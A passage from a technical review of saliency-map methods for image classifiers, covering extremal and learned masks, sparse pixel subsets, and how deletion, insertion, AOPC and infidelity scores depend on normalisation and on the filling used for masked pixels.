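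To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by ones. If a four-pixel mask should keep half the pixels, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). Mask values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 are sorted into (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), and the squared differences from the target add up to 0.10. A very large weight on this error forces the mask to have nearly the right area and nearly all its values at 0 or 1. To make the mask smooth, the method spreads each point of a coarse grid into a soft disc and takes the largest value where discs overlap. Ordinary blurring would average the values and leave small regions only half visible.

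In principle, finding an extremal mask also shows that no smaller mask can reach the same score. But this holds only if the search found the best mask, which gradient descent does not guarantee, and only for smooth masks with blurred filling. Testing six mask areas also gives only a rough estimate of the smallest area that can reach the score. The searches take a lot of computation too. Six searches of 1,600 steps each take 9,600 forward and backward passes, compared with 8,000 forward passes for RISE on ResNet-50.

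Fong and colleagues also tested whether showing the network more of an image always raises its score. In 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, larger masks scored at least as high as smaller ones, up to the extremal area. This is partly a consequence of the search method, because a larger mask can usually contain the smaller one and put the extra area where it does least harm. The figure therefore does not conflict with Kelly and Chockler's example, in which restoring a few pixels changed the classification from ladybug to newt. Part of an image can also score higher than the whole, as the best 15% of a porcupine photograph did.

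### A network that draws the mask

Dabkowski and Gal replaced the search for each image with a second network, which they trained once to draw masks for a given classifier. It minimises

λ1 × roughness + λ2 × average of M − log(p of kept region) + λ3 × (p of the rest)^λ4

where p is the probability of the chosen class. One mask thus has to both preserve the evidence and remove it from the rest of the image. The exponent λ4, which they set to 0.3 for ImageNet, makes even small leftovers costly: a probability of 0.01 outside the mask still counts as 0.25.

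The researchers trained the masking network on 250,000 images. They switched the filling at random between a strong blur and a random colour with noise, so the network could not adapt to one kind. In 30% of cases they also asked for a class absent from the picture and penalised any mask. Without this, the network ignored the requested class and always marked the main object.

Once trained, the masking network produces over a hundred masks per second without querying the classifier. It predicts what would matter to the classifier from what it learned on the training images. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masking network may have its own biases. Their masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar, which could mean that the two classifiers use the same evidence or that both masking networks learned to outline objects.

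In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained some masking networks against one fixed ResNet-50 and others against a changing pool of 30 versions of it, which they kept training on masked images. Boxes drawn around the masks missed the labelled object in 35.7% of cases with the fixed classifier and 33.4% with the pool. But a pool-trained mask marks whatever could be useful to any classifier of this kind, and Phang and colleagues warn that it may not explain a particular one, so the lower error rate is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

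### Pixel subsets that look meaningless

Smooth masks are based on the assumption that real evidence comes in compact regions. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their search, run on the 32 × 32 photographs of CIFAR-10, hides pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, until all are hidden. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches a threshold, such as 99%. Hidden pixels take the mean value of the dataset.

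On average, fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, were enough. A ResNet-18 classified 95.2% of the full images correctly, and 94.8% when given only the 5% of pixels that the search ranked highest. With a random 5%, it did no better than chance. Four people shown such 5% subsets named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people shown full images. On ImageNet, subsets averaging 9% of the image were enough for Inception v3, another convolutional network, to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the image borders. In a picture of a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table.

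Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They argue that a faithful method should show such pixels if the network relies on them, and that methods built to produce sensible-looking maps may mislead users. This is a serious objection to the safeguards against fooling patterns, because a coarse, smooth mask cannot show scattered evidence even when the network uses it.

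The subsets are certainly sufficient, because the researchers ran the network on them. It is harder to establish whether the network uses these pixels when it processes the whole photograph. The kept pixels have their original values, which distinguishes the subsets from ordinary adversarial examples, but the other 95% of the picture is now a flat colour, and the arrangement of gaps is unlike anything in the training data.

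The location of the pixels also depends on the search. For one network, they clustered along the bottom edge, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way their search breaks ties. A faster, gradient-based search found different subsets that were equally sufficient. The subsets are also specific to the network. One ResNet-18 classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but another with the same design and training data reached only 25.8% on the same subsets.

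To test whether the subsets merely exploit one network's overconfidence, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the 5% subsets. These were almost as accurate as networks trained on full images, even when a different type of network had chosen the pixels, and the researchers concluded that the subsets contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. But the first network chose the pixels to support its own prediction, even in the test images, so the choice itself can reveal that prediction. ResNet-20 scored 92.5% with full images but 94.9% with the 5% subsets chosen by the stronger ResNet-18. Hiding 95% of the image is unlikely to make classification easier, so ResNet-20 was probably inferring ResNet-18's predictions from the choice of pixels.

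One result does connect the subsets to behaviour on intact images. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them and lower confidence would normally require more pixels. On balance, such a subset is both a faithful explanation and an artefact. It correctly shows that these pixels suffice when this filling replaces the rest of the image. But the search determines which of many sufficient subsets appears, and none of the experiments shows that this one drove the original decision.

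### Training on the score that grades the map

All these methods optimise some measure of importance, and a similar measure often serves to grade them. Dabkowski and Gal proposed a metric that crops the image to the tightest box around the salient region, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier again:

log(area of the crop, or 0.05 if it is smaller) − log(probability of the class)

Lower scores are better on this metric, which is close to the preserving part of their training objective. Their masking network scored 0.318, and the best competing method they tested scored 0.415. Phang and colleagues found the same advantage among masks trained for a single goal, where those trained to preserve a fixed classifier's prediction scored best.

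They also scored a constant mask that keeps the central half of every image. It got −0.09, better than the −0.03 of the best masking network they trained in those experiments. A constant mask contains no information about the classifier, so a good score on this metric need not come from a good explanation. The mask did well because ImageNet photographs usually have the object in the middle. The result depends on the classifier and images, since in Dabkowski and Gal's own test the central box scored 0.645, much worse than the masking network.

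*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to draw maps by directly optimizing the field's two standard scores. These track the class score as the most important pixels are removed (deletion, where lower is better) or added (insertion, where higher is better). Both scores depend only on how the map orders the pixels. A small change to the map usually leaves that order the same, but occasionally it abruptly swaps two pixels, so ordinary gradients are useless for training.

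The method therefore replaces the strict order with partial ranks. It compares each region's value with a series of evenly spaced targets, one per rank, and gives closer matches more weight. It then rescales the weights until they add up to 1 for each region and for each rank. A region might end up 70% in third place and 30% in fourth, so it would be 70% hidden when the top three regions are removed. The safeguards resemble those of 2017. Training ranks the cells of a coarse grid whose size and position change at random, and a penalty discourages isolated peaks.

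Most of the experiments used vision transformers, but one used ConvNeXt Small, a modern convolutional network. These are the averages over black, mean-colour and blurred fillings for the predicted class:

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.275 | 0.627 |
| Learned ranking, one pass | 0.174 | 0.591 |
| Learned ranking, three extra gradient steps | 0.158 | 0.608 |

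Even after training on both scores, the method beats Grad-CAM only on deletion.

The deletion score is an imperfect measure of faithfulness because masked images can also lower it by looking strange. Training on the score can exploit this as easily as it can find evidence, so a better score shows only that the training worked. Other tests are needed to show whether the map is more faithful. Schinagl and colleagues recognise that the scores are only proxies and ran several such tests.

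Two of the tests, both on a vision transformer, remove or add pixels in the order the map gives, so they share much of the training objective. The learned maps came first on the one that fills in removed pixels by interpolation, and second on the one that takes the size of the map's values into account. A third test compared the maps with object outlines, and they did nearly as well as the best method. This test measures plausibility, and the maps' sharp outlines may come partly from DINOv3, a separate vision model that supplies image features to the network that draws the maps.

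Schinagl and colleagues also applied a map-drawing network to a classifier it had not been trained on. The difference between the insertion and deletion scores fell only from 0.715 to 0.650. They present this as robustness, but it also means that maps made for a different classifier can reach about 90% of the original score. These maps also scored higher than those of a rival method, which reached 0.624 by searching for the best map for each image on the classifier being tested. Much of the score must therefore reflect what the two classifiers have in common, perhaps mostly the position of the object.

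In the most informative test, the correct answer was known because the researchers had retrained a vision transformer with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses. The retrained classifier correctly classified all sunglasses pictures with the circle. The map-drawing network, trained on the original classifier, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Up to five gradient steps through the retrained classifier gradually moved the map onto the circle. The test covers one class and one very conspicuous cue, but it shows the risk of drawing maps in a single pass. If the classifier has changed since the map-drawing network was trained, the map can still describe the old classifier.

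## Scoring a map by deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion and insertion scores developed from a 2015 test on handwritten digits. To check whether layer-wise relevance propagation picks out pixels that the network depends on, Bach and colleagues changed those pixels and tracked the network's output score. Later versions differ in what they replace the pixels with, how many they replace at once, and how they reduce the resulting curve to a single number.

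### From flipped pixels to an area

Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, so multiplying by −1 flips a pixel's color. They flipped pixels in about 2,000 images of threes and fours. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when they started with the pixels that had the highest positive relevance, and slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. Some of the high-ranking pixels were blank, such as those in the gap on the left of a three, which is evidence that the digit is not an eight. Flipping the top-ranked pixels there turned threes into eights.

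A colour photograph has no obvious equivalent of flipping. Bach and colleagues pointed out that a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, instead filled squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. They called this order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The reverse order, least relevant first, is LeRF. They summarised the MoRF curve as the "area over the perturbation curve":

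AOPC = average over images of [ 1/(L + 1) × sum for k = 0 to L of ( f(x0) − f(xk) ) ]

Here x0 is the intact image, xk is the image after k replacements, f is the class score and L is the number of replacements. A high AOPC means the score fell early. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the top of the ranking.

They also ran the test with a random ordering. This control is essential because hiding 15.7% of a photograph usually lowers the score somewhat, whatever the order. Layer-wise relevance propagation beat the random ordering by the widest margin on all three photograph collections. Gradient maps did worse than random on one of them, a set of scenes that differed from the network's training images.

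### The deletion and insertion algorithms

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the process until no original pixels were left. Their deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Record the class probability for the intact image.
3. Replace the next batch of pixels with a constant value and record the probability again.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is replaced.
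5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels replaced, and take the area under the curve.

Suppose an image has four patches, A to D, and two maps rank them differently.

| Patches replaced | Map 1 (A, B, C, D) | Map 2 (C, A, B, D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Deletion score | 0.294 | 0.419 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives the first and last values half weight, so the score of map 1 is (0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.025) / 4 = 0.294. Lower is better, so map 1 ranks first. The AOPC of the same curves, where higher is better, is 0.57 for map 1 and 0.47 for map 2. On a single image, the two measures always rank the maps the same way if deletion runs to the end, because every map then has the same first and last points. If the test stops early, the last points can differ, and the two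 measures can then rank the maps differently.

The insertion score starts from a baseline image and restores the original pixels, most important first. The figures in the table fit a simple network in which the baseline scores 0.05 and patches A, B, C and D add 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Inserting the patches in map 1's order gives scores of 0.05, 0.55, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.9, with an area under the curve of 0.656. Map 2's area is 0.531, so map 1 also does better on insertion.

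Insertion gives the same scores as LeRF in reverse order, as long as both tests use the same baseline image. With n patches, inserting k of them gives the image that LeRF reaches after n − k removals. Under map 1, for example, LeRF removes D, then C, B and A, and the scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.05. Insertion gives these scores from last to first, so the areas under the two curves are equal.

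Deletion and insertion give the network different images. After one step, deletion leaves B, C and D visible, while insertion shows only A. A map therefore scores well on deletion if it ranks necessary regions first, and on insertion if it ranks sufficient regions first.

### Why the two scores use different fillings

Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, and for insertion they started from a blurred copy of the image. Restoring pixels on a plain background creates shapes with sharp edges, and they warn that a classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. A blurred background has little fine detail and makes the edges softer. It also raised the insertion scores of every method they tested.

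They rejected blur for deletion because it hides too little. A good classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings and the coarse information that remains. A constant value removes more, but it produces the same sharp edges they wanted to avoid in insertion. They say deletion aims to "fool the classifier as quickly as possible", which is not quite the same as removing the evidence it used. The choice of fill can even change which map scores best, as the next section explains.

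The published pseudocode for insertion mistakenly records the score of the intact image as the first value, although the procedure starts from the blurred image.

### The RISE comparison of 2018

Petsiuk and colleagues compared their own method, RISE, with three others on the ImageNet validation images, using the class that the network ranked first.

| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
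|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE had the best score in every column. Its scores on ResNet-50 varied by less than 0.001 over three runs, so random variation in the masks does not explain its lead there. The deletion result on VGG-16 is less certain, because RISE led LIME by only 0.003 and RISE's standard deviation was 0.0025.

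The comparison also favoured RISE in some ways. On ResNet-50, RISE used eight times as many masked images as LIME. It also builds its maps from the network's responses to masked images, which is close to what the test measures. According to *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduced another perturbation method, such maps should do well on these scores for that reason. The table doesn't include a random ordering, so it doesn't show how much of each score a map could get by chance.

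Insertion scores are better on ResNet-50, but all four methods have better deletion scores on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the values are better for ResNet-50 because it is the better classifier, which does not explain the deletion scores. A likely explanation for both results is that ResNet-50 gives higher probabilities throughout, which improves insertion scores and worsens deletion scores without any change in the quality of the maps.

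### Starting probability and normalisation

Brunke and colleagues make a similar point about single images. If the network gives one image a probability of 0.4 and another 0.9, the first probability can fall by at most 0.4, so that image's AOPC cannot get as high. The deletion score has the opposite bias. If an image starts at 0.1 and stays there however many pixels are deleted, its deletion score is 0.1. That looks far better than map 1's 0.294, although the image's map may not have found any pixels that matter to the network. Testing two methods on the same images keeps either from gaining an unfair advantage this way, but images with high starting probabilities still count for more in the average.

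*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) compared nine attribution methods on 12 convolutional networks, some trained to resist adversarial changes. The deletion and insertion scores both followed the networks' confidence closely, and maps that did well on insertion tended to do badly on deletion. The paper suggests that the scores reflected differences in confidence between ordinary and robust networks more than the quality of the maps, so comparing deletion scores across networks is risky.

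One remedy is to rescale each curve. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide it by its highest value. This works if the intact image has the highest score, but masking sometimes raises the score, and then the divisor depends on the map. Take two deletion curves for one image:

- Map X: 0.5, 1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0
- Map Y: 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0

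Map Y is better than map X because its curve is never higher, and its unscaled area is 0.24, compared with 0.39 for X. But dividing each curve by its own highest value raises Y's area to 0.48 and leaves X's at 0.39, so X scores better. Dividing by the score of the intact image avoids this problem.

Even then, the best possible score depends on how the network combines evidence. In the earlier picture with two goldfish and an irrelevant patch, an ideal map ranks both fish above the patch. If the network needs both fish, the deletion curve is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the area is 0.17. If either fish is enough, the curve is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.5, although the ranking is just as good.

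Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that the problem arises even without such interactions. They give two linear models the same four inputs, all equal to 1. One has the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct attributions are simply the weights, yet the average drop in the output is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores better only because it relies on fewer inputs. Their solution is to place each result between the worst and best possible ones:

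normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Both linear models then score 1. Finding the exact limits requires testing every possible order of the features, which is feasible only for very short inputs. For longer ones, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the few most extreme at each step. With 50 superpixels and a beam of five, this would take roughly 12,000 runs of the network per image.

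They tested the idea on language models, where the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. Normalisation changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. It cannot change which of two maps scores higher on a single image, but it can change their averages over many images because it weights the images differently. For photographs, the deletion order that lowers the score fastest may also be the one that creates the most misleading masked images, so a map that reaches the upper limit may not be faithful.

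### Batches, grids and averages

The number of pixels in each batch also affects the score. *Believe The HiPe* replaces 1% of the pixels at each step, so each curve takes about 100 network calls. Brunke and colleagues replaced one pixel at a time, which takes 50,176 calls for a 224 × 224 image. Larger batches save time but hide differences in ranking, because two maps that differ only in the order of pixels within a batch get the same score. If the four-patch test removes two patches at a time, the deletion scores become 0.338 for map 1 and 0.388 for map 2, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.125 to 0.05.

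Changing the map's resolution can improve one score while worsening the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested its own black-box method with different grid sizes on MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. Across those sizes, the insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340, while the deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090. The paper uses this trade-off to explain why RISE does well on insertion and its own method does well on deletion. It treats deletion as the better test because the first masked images are still close to the original.

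An average score can also hide which method does better on most images. Brunke and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did better than RISE on a photograph of a chimpanzee but worse on one of a beacon. Suppose method P has a deletion score of 0.10 and method Q 0.12 on each of nine images, but on a tenth P scores 0.50 and Q 0.10. Q has the better (lower) average, 0.118 against 0.14, even though P wins on nine of the ten images. Reporting the share of images each method wins alongside the average would show this.

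### Comparing predicted and observed changes

Gomez and colleagues rescaled the values in a saliency map of a bird so that the highlighted area shrank to a small spot. The two maps look very different, but their deletion and insertion scores were identical because the rescaling did not change the ranking of the pixels.

Deletion correlation and insertion correlation test whether larger saliency values go with larger effects on the class score. Deletion correlation compares each region's value with the drop in the score when that region is removed, and insertion correlation compares it with the rise when the region is added. On ResNet-50, RISE reached a deletion correlation of 0.57, while five other methods scored between 0.31 and 0.36. All six had insertion correlations slightly below zero. The deletion correlations may be inflated, because a score already close to zero cannot fall much further.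 The lower-valued regions, which are removed later, will then show small drops whether or not they matter.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the map's own order by hiding random sets of pixels. They define a property called sensitivity-n. A map has it if, for every set S of n features,

sum of the attributions in S = f(x) − f(x with the features in S set to zero)

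When n is the total number of features, this is the completeness property of integrated gradients. Hiding one feature at a time satisfies it for n = 1 by construction. None of the five methods studied satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot describe interactions between features.

The four-patch network is additive, so a map with the values 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 predicts every drop exactly. A flatter map with the values 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.18 has the same order and total, so it gets the same deletion and insertion scores. But it predicts that hiding A will lower the network's score by 0.25, when the real drop is 0.5.

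Since real networks rarely satisfy the property, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely the two sides of the equation correlate over 100 random sets for each n. Hiding one feature at a time best predicted the effects of small sets, but its correlation fell as the sets grew, and integrated gradients was better for large ones. On one digit, the deletion curves of these two methods crossed after about 20 pixels, which the area under each curve would not show.

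Correlation has a blind spot of its own, because it ignores the scale of the values. For single patches, the flatter map above still has a correlation of 0.96 with the true drops. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, therefore measure the squared error:

infidelity = average over changes I of [ I · φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here I is a change to the image, φ is the map, and I · φ is the sum over all pixels of the change at each pixel times the map's value there. If the test only hides whole regions, this is the sum of the map's values for the hidden regions. Lower infidelity is better. When the test hides one patch at a time, the correct map of the four-patch network has an infidelity of 0 and the flatter map has an infidelity of 0.022.

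The result depends heavily on which changes the test includes. These are the infidelities of three maps for the goldfish picture when either fish is enough:

| Map (fish A, fish B, background C) | Hiding one patch | Hiding two patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The blank map gets a perfect score if the test hides one patch at a time. If the test hides pairs of patches, the perfect map gives the irrelevant background a value of −0.5, which cancels the value of one fish when the other is still visible. Using sets with different numbers of patches in the same test makes such artefacts less likely.

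Yeh and colleagues prove that several methods are each optimal for some choice of changes. The one-at-a-time map is optimal when pixels are hidden one at a time, Shapley values when changes are weighted as in Kernel SHAP, and the gradient when changes are tiny. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. For photographs they recommend hiding random squares, because hiding scattered pixels removes little that their neighbours don't also show. On ImageNet, their own map had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for integrated gradients, because they optimised it for this test.

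They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. Sixteen participants saw pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, and used saliency maps to work out which half a classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with a map optimised for infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with plain gradients. This is encouraging, but the changes in this test hid exactly the two halves that participants had to choose between, and few real users can narrow the question down that far in advance.

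Such measures can disagree for reasons other than noise. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare infidelity with two simpler measures: the drop in the score when the selected features are removed, and the drop when only those features are kept. These correspond to single points on the deletion and insertion curves. They show that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that evaluators should first decide what an explanation is supposed to show about the model and then justify the test on that basis. Deletion suits a map meant to show which regions are necessary for the decision, while infidelity or sensitivity-n suits one whose values are meant to predict the size of each perturbation's effect.

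## How the replacement pixels affect the test

Deletion scores, insertion scores and infidelity all compare a region's real pixels with their replacements. The replacements can add evidence of their own, because the network processes them like any other part of the image. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that nobody has justified treating any replacement as free of information.

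### What each filling adds

Filling a masked region with black or grey can add evidence for the wrong class, because real objects have those colours. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the labelled object in ImageNet photographs and ran ResNet-50 on the masked images. When the fill was black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse, and a bee-eater, a colourful bird, for a kite or a vulture. The black patch was evidence for those birds, which lowered accuracy and made the background look less useful to the network than it was.

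The outline of a filled region is also evidence of the object's class, since a black patch in the shape of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners. The rearranged mask hides the same area but destroys the outline. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. With black or grey filling, accuracy rose less than expected for sunglasses and obelisks. For some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could even be higher with the original mask, which covered exactly the shirt, than with the rearranged one.

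A filling can also raise the score of a class without any outline. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested ResNet-50 on images that consisted entirely of one filling, and the network classified some of them with high confidence. A neutral filling would have given all classes nearly equal scores.

Blur and mean colours are less conspicuous, but they hide less of the image. Even a fully blurred ImageNet photograph can remain roughly recognisable. Mean-colour filling barely affected the "Eskimo dog" prediction described earlier. Sokol and Flach explain that neighbouring segments get slightly different colours, so the edges of the dog remain visible. Filling hides even less when segments are smaller, because each one already has a nearly uniform colour. *What Pixels Are Enough?* still uses the mean of each colour channel in its deletion test, but adds a second test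 that estimates missing pixels from their neighbours and adds noise.

Random noise destroys the original content but introduces a texture that photographs rarely have. Inpainting uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible content. This avoids strange textures but may recreate the evidence that the perturbation removed.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, gave the name missingness bias to the systematic shift in a network's predictions that masking itself causes. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on intact images:

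missingness bias = sum over classes c of q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

The bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ q(c) log(q(c)/p(c)), where p(c) is the share of intact images that the network assigns to class c and q(c) is the share of randomly masked images that it assigns to c. It is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. If a network labels half of the intact scans "tumour" and half "healthy", but labels 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms.

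The measure uses only the total share of scans given each label. If masking made the network swap the two labels on every scan, the shares would still be half and half and the measured bias would be zero. The measure can also count a reasonable response as bias, because a scan whose tumour is hidden should perhaps be classified as healthy. Sridhar and colleagues checked for this by leaving the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, unmasked, and found that their classifier still shifted towards "healthy".

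Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as "tokens", so it can run with some patches left out, whereas a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. The researchers blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels for ResNet-50 and dropped them for ViT-S.

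When half of the patches were hidden at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The transformer's predictions remained almost evenly spread over the classes. Jain and colleagues reported the concentration as a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly predictions are spread. If the predictions on intact images are evenly spread, this fall equals the divergence defined above.

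When patches of one flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 labelled it "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were hidden, while the transformer labelled it "flatworm" or "sea slug". Once a quarter of the image was hidden, ResNet-50's new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture. Its predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost evidence.

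The comparison changes both the network and the masking method, but most of the difference seems to come from the network. When Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer, it showed more bias than with dropped patches but still much less than ResNet-50. Three other convolutional networks and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes gave similar results to the ordinary ResNet-50, as did filling with the mean colour, a random colour or noise. Blur and very large patches reduced the bias without removing it.

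The bias also affects maps built from masked images. Jain and colleagues made LIME maps of ResNet-50 with eight different filling colours, and the top-ranked patches for different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. They then hid the top-ranked patches of four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a second ResNet-50 trained with a different random seed, one from the transformer, and a random one. ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four. In the same test on the transformer, predictions changed fastest when the patches came from its own map, and hiding the random map's patches had little effect.

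The test that compared the four maps also blacked out patches. If black squares disrupt the network wherever they fall, every map would score about the same on this test. The ResNet-50 result therefore does not show that its LIME map was no better than chance.

### Lost evidence or a confused network

Masked photographs are usually out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the network's training data. A falling deletion score can therefore reflect either lost evidence or the network's unreliable response to an unfamiliar image.

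The confusion can be large enough to reverse a result. Balasubramanian and Feizi removed 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet photographs, either at random or most important first according to published importance maps, and measured the area under ResNet-50's accuracy curve. A smaller area means accuracy fell faster. The last row of the table uses their own method, described below, which avoids filling the hidden region with a colour.

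| Masking | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 |
| Inside the layers | 0.577 | 0.484 |

With black or grey filling, removing random patches did more damage than removing the important ones. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute this to random removal leaving scattered squares that look like a maze or a crossword, while important patches tend to lie together. With masking inside the layers, removing the important patches did more damage, as it should.

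Wang and Wang found the same problem with single pixels. On VGG-16, masking pixels at random initially lowered the class score faster than masking them in Grad-CAM's order. Grad-CAM marks solid areas, while randomly chosen pixels are isolated. To separate the effect of isolation from that of relevance, they masked random selections from the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than either Grad-CAM's own order or fully random masking. The advantage over Grad-CAM's order was greatest when about half of the top-ranked pixels were masked, because the masked pixels were then both relevant and scattered.

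A map can thus score better on the deletion test just because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. In Wang and Wang's comparison, plain gradients and two related methods, all of which rank isolated pixels highly, always beat the methods that mark connected areas. Comparing a map with a random ordering does not correct for this, because random pixels are scattered too. A fairer control would be to hide regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

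### Different fillings, different winners

The best deletion order depends on the filling even for a linear model, which applies the same weights to every input and so processes altered images the same way as the originals. For example, if the model has weights 3, 1 and 2 and an image's three pixels have brightness 0.1, 1 and 0.6, where 0 is black and 1 is white, the score is 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.5. Replacing a pixel of brightness x and weight w with a filling of brightness a lowers the score by w × (x − a).

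| Pixel | Weight | Brightness | Fall with black filling | Fall with white filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

The best deletion order starts with the largest fall in score. With black filling, that order is 3, 2, 1, and the score falls from 2.5 to 1.3, then 0.3, then 0. With white filling, it is 2, 3, 1. Pixel 2 comes first because it is already white, so replacing it changes nothing, while replacing either of the other two raises the score. The order switches at a fill brightness of 0.2, so mid-grey filling gives the same order as white.

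Picard and colleagues turned this dependence into two propositions about linear models. They concern the following maps, with the values each would give in the example:

- The gradient map gives each pixel its weight: 3, 1 and 2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gives the same values.
- Gradient × input multiplies each weight by the pixel's brightness: 0.3, 1 and 1.2. Integrated gradients from a black baseline and hiding single pixels with black give the same order.
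- RISE with black filling gives 1.4, 1.75 and 1.85, which is half of each gradient × input value plus a constant of 1.25, so the order is again the same.

According to the first proposition, gradient × input, integrated gradients, RISE and single-pixel hiding all achieve the best possible deletion score when deleted pixels are set to zero (black). This is correct, although the printed proof omits a minus sign in an intermediate step.

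The second proposition states that the gradient map and SmoothGrad are optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each deleted pixel, but this is backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so it raises the expected score by half the pixel's weight. To keep the curve low, the test should delete the pixels with the smallest weights first. In the example, the best order is 2, 3, 1, with expected scores of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5.5. The gradient map's order, 1, 3, 2, gives 2.5, 4, 5 and 5.5, the worst result of any order. The proposition would hold for noise with a negative average, and all orders would tie if the average were zero. The same correction applies where the paper extends the result to insertion.

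The experiments in the paper replace the pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. For a linear model, this is equivalent on average to filling the pixel with mid-grey.

These corrections do not change the main conclusion, since the best order still depends on the filling. The formula w × (x − a) also shows why, because for a linear model it is exactly the map produced by hiding single pixels with the filling a. Such a map is therefore always optimal in a test that uses the same filling. Choosing black for the test favours methods that also use black.

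### Rankings under eleven fillings

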